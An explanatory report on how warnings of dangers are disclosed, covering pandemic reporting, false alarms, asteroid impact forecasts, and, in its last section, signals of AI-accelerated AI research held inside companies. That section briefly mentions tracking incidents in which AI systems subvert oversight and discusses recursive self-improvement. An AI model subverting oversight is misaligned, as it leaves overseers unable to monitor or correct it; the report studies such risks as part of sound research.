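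Governments are struggling to apply something like this to future pandemics. WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left out an annex on sharing pathogens, and they cannot sign the Agreement until they adopt it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Member states missed their first deadline, in May 2026. At the September talks they still had not agreed what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). In November they reaffirmed their commitment to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

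Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, objects that tying benefits to the use of shared data would hinder the scientific collaboration that produces vaccines quickly. He also thinks it would give poorer countries little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. Governments could instead require manufacturers to share products as a condition of authorising and selling them.

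The meningitis scheme fits Love's proposal better than it fits a bargain over data, because countries reported their evidence without waiting for payment and received vaccine under an existing rule. A country that has to negotiate the reward for each sample has a reason to withhold the sample during the negotiation, as Indonesia did with its bird flu samples in a dispute over access to vaccines.

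### Newspapers, the internet and rumours

McAlarnen and colleagues examined 318 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009 and measured the time from the first record of each to the first public report. Countries with freer newspapers and more internet users had shorter lags. If publicity mainly frightened governments into hiding outbreaks, those countries should have had longer ones. Their model predicts a lag of more than a month in a country with no internet users and one day in a country where 75 in 100 people are online.

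The model assumes that an undisclosed outbreak has the same chance of becoming public each day. If that chance is *p*, the average lag is (1 − *p*)/*p* days, so an average lag of one day means a daily chance of 50%, and an average lag of 30 days means a daily chance of about 3%. For China, the predicted lag was 13.3 days in 2003 and 5.7 days in 2009.

The lag for SARS was 87 days. With an average of 13.3 days, the model gives a lag that long a probability of about 0.2%. A country's internet use and press freedom evidently do not capture officials' decisions to suppress a particular outbreak. The model also does not control for time, and laboratories and international rules improved between 1996 and 2009 while internet use grew, so the true effect of the internet is probably smaller than a month.

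Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013), in *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, matched 322 reports of bird flu and swine flu in the WHO's official bulletin, from 2003 to mid-2009, with reports of the same events on ProMED, an open channel. ProMED was 4.09 days ahead on average, though the gap ranged from 54 days ahead to 37 days behind. The gap narrowed after 2003.

The odds that ProMED led official reports by more than three days were about ten times higher in free countries than in unfree ones, even though official news is slowest in authoritarian countries. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 65. A plausible explanation is that ProMED depends on local doctors and journalists, who can speak sooner in a free country, while the health ministry still takes time to check and approve a report. In an unfree country, ProMED's sources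 and the ministry may both wait for the same official, so a short lead can mean that both reports were late.

### Who hides an outbreak inside a country

A warning has to pass through many people before a health ministry sees it, but studies of countries treat each government as a single decision-maker. For *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 people trained in field epidemiology who worked in 19 countries and territories, and interviewed 16 of them.

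| Obstacle to reporting | Share who said it had a high impact |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | 50% |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 43% |
| Fear of media exposure | 41% |
| Pressure not to report | 39% |
| Fear of economic damage | 36% |

One interviewee had investigated cholera in a tourist town whose officials did not want to declare an outbreak. Another described a province that blocked a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because a new disease would cause trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. Doctors there who thought a disease too dangerous to leave to the formal system would contact someone they knew at the national ministry. A third interviewee said officials confirmed and responded to an outbreak first and wrote to the WHO a week or two later, well beyond the 24 hours the Regulations allow.

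The survey respondents were volunteers, three-quarters of them in lower-middle-income countries, so the percentages do not describe the region as a whole. Most of those in high-income countries thought economic fears had no effect. The fears that respondents described were mostly of bosses and reporters, which international rules on trade bans do not address. Among respondents, 45% saw a high impact in rewarding people who report, compared with 20% for punishing people who fail to. One official tells provincial staff that a preliminary report is neither right nor wrong, which makes it safer to send one early. For much the same reason, American aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes.

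### The first coronavirus genome

In Wuhan in December 2019, officials at several levels obstructed warnings. According to Think Global Health, local officials played down both SARS and COVID-19 early on, probably to avoid economic harm and disruption to political meetings. On 30 December, notices from Wuhan's health authority about an unexplained pneumonia leaked onto social media, and ProMED passed on the news that night. The authority confirmed a cluster of cases the next day. The WHO asked China for details on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January. That same day, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group.

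The news was now out, but laboratories abroad could not test for the virus without its genetic sequence, which Chinese scientists had.

- 28 December: A laboratory in Beijing submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public American database. GenBank asked for technical details, received none and did not publish it.
- 3 January: China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission.
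- 5 January: Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished its own sequence and warned the health authorities.
- 11 January: Edward Holmes, a colleague of Zhang's in Sydney, posted the Shanghai sequence online with Zhang's agreement. The Chinese authorities released others soon afterwards.
- 12 January: Officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".
- 13 January: The WHO published a test from a group in Berlin, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine.

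The sequence was therefore ready at least 14 days before its release, and the Shanghai version 6 days before. Within two days of the release, there was a test and a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. The vaccine design depended on the release, but the Berlin group had already begun designing its test from related viruses, so the release only partly explains how quickly the test appeared.

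Early estimates put the doubling time of cases in Wuhan at about a week, so the epidemic there would have grown roughly fourfold in those 14 days. Releasing the sequence earlier could have let hospitals elsewhere start looking for cases two weeks sooner, though it would not have stopped the growth by itself.

This episode supports both views. The leak revealed the outbreak within hours, which private channels had not done. But officials responded to the publicity by tightening control over what was still secret, including the sequence. The Associated Press later reported that competition between Chinese laboratories had also contributed to the delay in releasing it, much as the wish for credit had kept ozone readings from being shared in 1983. In the end, one scientist defied an order and made the sequence public.

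### What tips the decision

A simple calculation brings these findings together. Suppose that a report costs a government *B* in bans and lost visitors but brings help worth *H*. If the government hides the outbreak, there is a chance *q* that outsiders discover it. It then suffers the same loss *B*, gets no help, and pays an extra cost *R* in lost trust and in the damage from an outbreak that has had longer to spread. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

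*q* > (*B* − *H*) / (*B* + *R*).

If *B* is 100, *R* is 25 and there is no help, a government should report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 80%. Help worth 50 lowers this threshold to 40%. If an alarming announcement then doubles *B* to 200, the threshold rises to 67%. With no help and no extra cost for concealment, a government does better by hiding the outbreak unless discovery is certain.

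Publicity can therefore speed up reporting or slow it down, because it affects both *q* and *B*. Independent publicity, from newspapers, travellers, ProMED or foreign laboratories, mostly raises the chance of discovery, which is probably why freer countries disclose sooner and why South Africa kept reporting variants. A loud official alarm mostly raises the losses that follow a report, as it did for the countries with Ebola in August 2014. Publicity is most likely to suppress a warning when an outbreak is small enough to conceal and a report brings only punishment, as with meningitis outside the African belt after 1988. The same calculation applies to a district official, who risks losing a job rather than trade and often has a better chance of avoiding discovery.

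Help seems the most dependable of these influences, since it worked even for countries that could have hidden their cases. Officials deciding whether to report an outbreak will not count on help unless it is in place beforehand.

Confidential reporting lowers *B* directly, and the Regulations allow some of it, since the WHO can keep a country's early notice private while it assesses the risk. Secrecy is reasonable for a few days while a laboratory confirms a result. Longer secrecy removes the pressure that made China confirm SARS in February 2003, and leaves doctors in other countries unaware of what to look for when an infected traveller arrives.

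## What public false alarms cost

A government that reports outbreaks within days will sometimes raise false alarms, and so will a newspaper or a doctor posting on ProMED. Supporters of confidentiality expect people who hear many false alarms to overreact to some and later ignore warnings. Supporters of openness answer that people can handle uncertain news, and that outsiders catch mistakes sooner when they can see the data.

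### Why people lean too hard on a public signal

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that a public signal can do harm even when it is honest and everyone reacts sensibly. In their model, each person chooses an action, such as how much to spend on preparing for a flood, and wants it both to suit the true size of the danger and to be close to what everyone else does. Everyone sees the same public signal of the danger, and each person also has a private signal with errors of its own. A signal's precision is 1 divided by its average squared error, so a more accurate signal has a higher precision.

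Let *a* be the precision of the public signal and *b* that of each private one. People who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). But someone who also wants to match other people has a second use for it, because it is the one thing everybody has seen. If *r*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching others, the weight rises to

*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

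Suppose that *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *r* = 0.75. When a person estimates the danger, they give the public signal a weight of 0.20. When they guess the average of other people's estimates, they give it 0.36, because they cannot see anyone else's private signal. When they guess what others guess about others, they give it 0.49. A person who wants to match the crowd takes all these layers of guessing into account and gives it 0.50.

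Morris and Shin measured the harm as the average squared distance between people's actions and the truth. They did not count any benefit from matching others, because in their model one person's gain from guessing the crowd correctly is another's loss. The expected loss is then

(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)²) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))².

| Precision of the public signal (*a*) | Weight its accuracy deserves | Weight people give it | Expected loss |
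|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | – | – | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

With *a* = 1, publishing the signal raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.31. If people gave the signal only the weight it deserves, the loss would fall to 0.20. In this example, publishing is better than not publishing only when *a* exceeds 2.

An error in the public signal pushes everyone the same way, while private errors tend to cancel out across a large population. Morris and Shin add that people who rely on the public signal have less reason to gather their own evidence.

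### Whether real signals are that poor

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on their article, argued that the same model actually favours openness. Making a public signal slightly more precise does harm only if *a*/*b* is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than 1/8, so the public signal would have to be over eight times as noisy as what a private person already knows. Publishing the signal is better than silence whenever *a* exceeds *b*(2*r* − 1), which is always less than *b*, so a public signal as accurate as the private ones always helps. Svensson thought central banks, the usual subject of this debate, easily exceed both thresholds because they spend far more on data than any private forecaster.

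In their published reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions and said the remaining question was empirical. They pointed out that the second hurdle approaches *b* when people care a great deal about matching each other. They also gave an example in which the authority and the public share a mistaken conventional wisdom. In that case, publishing the authority's best estimate can do more harm than publishing a less accurate estimate from an independent source.

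Cornand and Heinemann (2013) tested the game in a laboratory in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*. People gave the public signal extra weight, and more of it when matching others mattered more, but not as much as the model predicts, so real overreaction may be milder. In contrast, James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's original conclusion is considerably stronger when the central bank can act directly as well as make announcements. This fits the view that warnings should go to those who can act on them.

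The first sign of a new danger is often much noisier than a central bank's figures, which supports Morris and Shin's argument that public information can do harm. But most people have no evidence of their own about an asteroid or a new virus, and Morris and Shin found that a more precise public signal always helps people who have no private information. The harm arises when people with decent evidence defer to a poor public signal, as some families in L'Aquila did when they gave up their habit of leaving the house after a tremor.

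The assumption that matching others has no social value is also wrong for many of the cases in this report. Governments that cut CFC production together achieved something none could have achieved alone. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that economists who value coordination have reached different conclusions.

### Tornado warnings

In the model, people know how accurate a signal is and hear it once. The fear of crying wolf is that repeated false alarms might teach people to ignore the next warning. American tornado warnings are a good place to look for this effect, because roughly three-quarters of them have been false alarms and the share varies from place to place.

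Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used that variation in a statistical model of tornado casualties from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, but this is the most direct evidence that false alarms lead to deaths.

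Later evidence is weaker. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) compared how residents of the south-eastern United States respond to warnings with the record of false alarms in their counties. Neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. Residents' beliefs about the share were unrelated to the real figure, and they overestimated how accurate warnings were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, not less. People are unlikely to be reacting to a false-alarm rate they do not know, although a few memorable false alarms could still affect them. However, Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries.

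False alarms also take up people's time. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. Those warnings covered whole counties, so even a correct one took time from many people whom the tornado would miss. Warning a smaller area saves some of that time without delaying the warning.

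Raising the threshold for a warning is a worse trade-off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that by 2017 forecasters were no more skilful than before but had become slower to issue warnings. They gave fewer false alarms, but they missed more tornadoes and left people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper he saw merit in the change. Whether it saves lives depends on the size of the false-alarm effect, on which the two studies disagree. A warning that is wrong three times in four is still worth heeding if the burden of taking shelter is less than a quarter of the harm that shelter would prevent in a real tornado.

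### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In early 1976 doctors isolated an unusual flu virus from recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that scientists then believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar, who ran its vaccination campaign, describe the response in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). A government advisory committee reviewed the findings on 10 March, and two weeks later President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

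The swine flu pandemic never came. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, describes how the memory of 1918 influenced the decision to vaccinate. Officials had a real reason not to wait, because flu can spread across a country faster than nurses can vaccinate people. But they could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus turned up somewhere else, as some experts at the time preferred.

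Manufacturers made some vaccine against the wrong strain and refused to supply any without protection from lawsuits. That summer an unexplained disease killed 34 people connected with a Philadelphia hotel. Investigators at first suspected swine flu, but it was Legionnaires' disease, which is bacterial. According to Christopher Klein, writing for the History Channel's website, the renewed fear of swine flu persuaded Congress to cover the companies' liability. Sencer and Millar later wrote that this coverage had unintentionally undermined confidence in the vaccine.

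Vaccination began in October. Some elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their shots, and doctors then noticed more cases than usual of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the campaign in December. By then 45 million people had been vaccinated, according to Sencer in *Swine-Origin Influenza*. Later estimates put the extra risk of the syndrome at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 extra cases.

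Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes the judgement that the affair "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". This is hard to test because Americans were losing trust in their government for other reasons in the 1970s. The direct harm is clearer. Publishing the Fort Dix findings injured nobody, and most of the harm came from what officials did with the warning. President Ford's announcement committed the government to vaccinating everyone because of an outbreak at one army base, and made it embarrassing to stop when months passed without another outbreak. In 1977 Congress's auditors recommended that officials who must decide on very limited data set dates in advance for a formal review. The officials involved thought they had already reviewed the decision several times, though less formally.

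### An asteroid scare that lasted a day

Brian Marsden ran the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union. On 11 March 1998 he announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass extremely close to Earth in October 2028. A note to the press said that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". An asteroid that size could kill hundreds of millions of people if it hit Earth, and the story made headlines around the world.

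*The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998), a critical account by an asteroid scientist, calls the whole episode a mistake. Marsden's practice was to hold new observations for a month, so nobody else could check his latest result, and he did not ask colleagues to look at it first. His centre had not calculated the odds of an impact either. A status note from that June, *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth*, describes the centre's phrase about a small chance as largely subjective.

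Two scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory asked for the data and received them about two hours later. Within hours of the release, they and a colleague in Helsinki had put the chance of impact at essentially zero. Marsden refused to issue a correction that evening and was still telling reporters at noon the next day that the asteroid could hit. He withdrew the warning late on 12 March, citing newly found images from 1990. Chapman says the images were not needed, because observations available by late December 1997 had already ruled out an impact.

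Supporters of openness can point out that the error lasted while the data were private and was corrected within hours of their release. But the December observations were already public, and no one had used them to check. Marsden (1999) complained of the "apathy" shown to the asteroid before his announcement and argued that the scare would never have happened if others had paid attention. He has a point, since open evidence helps only if somebody examines it. His critics reply that a few telephone calls would have drawn the same attention without the headlines.

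The scare did little lasting damage. Chapman (1999) notes in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that governments spent nothing on a collision thirty years away, while false earthquake forecasts have cost counties millions. He thinks astronomers did lose some credibility. Afterwards, NASA and the Union began drafting rules for checking alarming results before announcing them. Chapman wanted observations released as fast as possible, but conclusions released only after a quick review by other experts, which he did not consider secretive. Astronomers handled two similar cases in 1999 more soberly.

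### Odds that everyone could watch

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city. Automatic systems soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and notices from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies, record how those odds changed.

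| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The odds had passed 1%, IAWN's threshold for a formal notice |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notified the United Nations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Astronomers resumed observing after a week of bright moonlight |
| 19 February | 1.5% | One more night of observations |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Another night |
| 23 February | 0.004% | New observations had excluded almost every collision path |

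The odds rose at first because better observations narrowed the asteroid's possible positions while Earth was still among them. Suppose an asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, sits on the line. The chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to over 3%. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. The European Space Agency explained this on the day its own estimate peaked at 2.8%, calling the rise "an expected result" and warning that the figure might keep rising before it fell (ESA, 2025).

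A forecast of a 3.1% chance of impact is not an error either if the asteroid misses. If astronomers' odds are accurate, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss. Marsden said only that the chance was "small", so people could not judge his forecast this way.

Several arrangements that did not exist in 1998 kept the episode orderly. The most important was probably independent checking. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the odds separately and compared results before IAWN sent its notice. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations from 63 stations, all sent to the Minor Planet Center, whose database is now free to the public. When the asteroid became too faint for all but the largest telescopes, IAWN divided the work but kept some overlap so that no result depended on a single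 telescope.

Experts had also agreed on the 1% threshold years earlier, so nobody had to decide in a hurry whether this asteroid deserved an alarm. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) told governments when new observations would be possible and that the odds might climb to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%. On 4 February the network's steering committee decided to issue another notice if the odds passed 10%, fell below 1%, or were still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view (IAWN (2025)). The planned all-clear went out on 24 February. NASA and ESA timed their first web announcements together, which left little room for a public quarrel like Marsden's with his colleagues.

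The response also stayed in proportion to the odds. A separate group that plans space missions against asteroids acts only when the chance of impact is above 1% and the asteroid is larger than 50 metres. It was too early for the group to do anything about 2024 YR4, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). Astronomers booked time on larger telescopes, which was inexpensive and the quickest way to find out whether the warning was right. In 1976, by contrast, a warning with no stated odds set off a national vaccination campaign.

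Some of this was luck. The possible impact was almost eight years off, no industry stood to lose from the warning, and a few clear nights could settle whether the asteroid would hit. But the 1998 scare had most of the same advantages, so they cannot explain why the later warning went so much better. Nobody seems to have measured whether the episode changed people's trust in astronomers. New telescopes will soon find many more such objects, and an expert quoted in *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) expects low-level alerts to become common and "not particularly newsworthy". If newspapers report each of them as a near miss anyway, astronomers may face the same problem tornado forecasters face now.

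## AI takeoff signals and who holds them

Astronomers in many countries could check the odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth because anyone with a large enough telescope could see it. Evidence about AI takeoff is much less evenly spread. A takeoff signal is a measurement suggesting that a takeoff has begun or is near. Some signals are public, but the most informative ones, such as how much of a company's research its own AI does, are held by the few companies that build the strongest models.

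### How AI could speed up AI research

Building a leading AI model takes engineering, such as writing code and keeping training running, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described handing a growing share of both to Claude. If AI does enough of this work, each model helps its makers build the next one sooner. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and might never do so.

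More help from AI does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build, each generation makes the work 1.5 times as fast, and each advance is 1.2 times as hard to find as the last. The next three generations then take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. With the two numbers swapped, they take 15, 19 and 23 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps getting more useful. Economists are trying to work out which case is more realistic. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published a note on one attempt to model whether the feedback between better AI and faster AI research could sustain itself.

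The tasks that AI does not speed up also hold back the rest. If AI makes a share *p* of a job *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If writing code were half of an engineer's job, and eight times the code meant eight times the speed, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

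Experiments also need chips. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' effort and the square root of the compute they can use, then quadrupling the effort on the same chips only doubles progress. A claim that AI has made staff several times more productive can therefore be true even if model progress has sped up much less.

### What stays inside the companies

A company can use a model in its own research without selling it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos, the company's top line of models.

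For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although the university researchers were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. The group is too small to show much about researchers in general, but its members know how the companies work.

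Model 2 also shows why public benchmarks might miss the start of a takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, compares Model 2's scores with those of earlier models. On Anthropic's general benchmark index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The test may be noisy, since Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer. But it measures something much closer to takeoff than the general index does, and only Anthropic can run it on Model 2.

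The usage data are closed too. An outsider can buy access to Claude but cannot see what Anthropic's staff ask it to do, how often they have to correct it, or how many chips they give it for experiments.

### Sorting the signals by holder

| Signal | Who holds the data | What outsiders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark indices | Anyone, for released models | Scores for each model | They leave out unreleased models |
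| Length of task a model can complete | METR and other testers | Estimates for each model | Testers are running out of long enough tasks |
| Code output | Code-hosting sites and AI companies | Totals, from time to time | It measures quantity, not quality |
| Revenue | AI companies | Published or leaked figures | It reflects demand more than research |
| Share of research that AI leads | AI companies | Occasional figures that the company chooses | Nobody outside can check them |
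| Compute spent on experiments | AI companies | Very little | It is commercially sensitive |
| Unreleased models' scores | AI companies | Some figures in risk reports | They come late, and the company picks the tests |

Public signals have shown AI progress accelerating before. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that task length as measured by METR began growing 40% faster that October. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI companies had found a better way to train models. The score can therefore start rising much faster without AI doing the research, and the index alone cannot identify the cause.

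METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length for software tasks was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in June that the length had been doubling about every four months, compared with seven earlier. But METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which was near the top of what its tasks could measure. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. Tests that reach their limit just as progress speeds up are not much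 use for detecting a takeoff.

Code output is rising quickly. Anthropic noted that programmers made roughly a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the hosting site GitHub in 2025, and were making 275 million a week by mid-2026. This shows that programmers have adopted AI, but most of them are not building AI models.

Revenue can also mislead, because the combined growth of several companies can speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing steadily at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another has 10 and grows 10-fold.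 Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

### What Anthropic disclosed in June

In June, Anthropic published figures that outsiders could not have collected. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, and cited METR's finding that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

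Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is more skeptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its staff lost all AI help but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considers that very unlikely. Staff may instead have been thinking of the tasks that AI does best.

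Other figures come closer to measuring research itself. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world gain, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

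Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic asked Claude models what they would have done at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model in November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that models' judgement is improving, but it comes only from cases where the researcher had chosen badly, so it does not show that models' judgement matches a researcher's.

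Anthropic decided which of these measurements to make and which to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes that companies and independent organisations track a standard set instead, including the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. All of these data would have to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also discusses indicators to watch. But it warns that new data might not settle the dispute over takeoff, because experts disagree about how AI research works. Two people who see that AI writes 80% of a company's code can draw opposite conclusions if one thinks the remaining 20% will be automated next and the other thinks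 it is the part that matters.

### Less than a factor of two, or about two

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

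Anthropic assesses itself against such rules in risk reports, and METR has checked its work. In February 2026 the company reported that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed in May but found the report's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR agreed with the conclusion partly because nobody had reported Claude Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research. That was reasonable evidence because the model was on sale and widely used, but nobody outside the company could supply the same evidence about Model 2.

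In August Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public report with a private version that METR staff could read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

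The public wording matched the company's central estimate, so it was not false. But because the threshold was also a factor of two, readers needed to know how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. Anthropic gave that information only to METR, whereas astronomers who put the chance of an asteroid impact at 3.1% gave the public that kind of information.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

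The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

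METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The report's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes scores for some unreleased models. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Current rate of improvement, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
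|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers together | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously did in two. METR limited its overall judgement to well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer. Progress could be slower on vaguer work, which makes up much of research.

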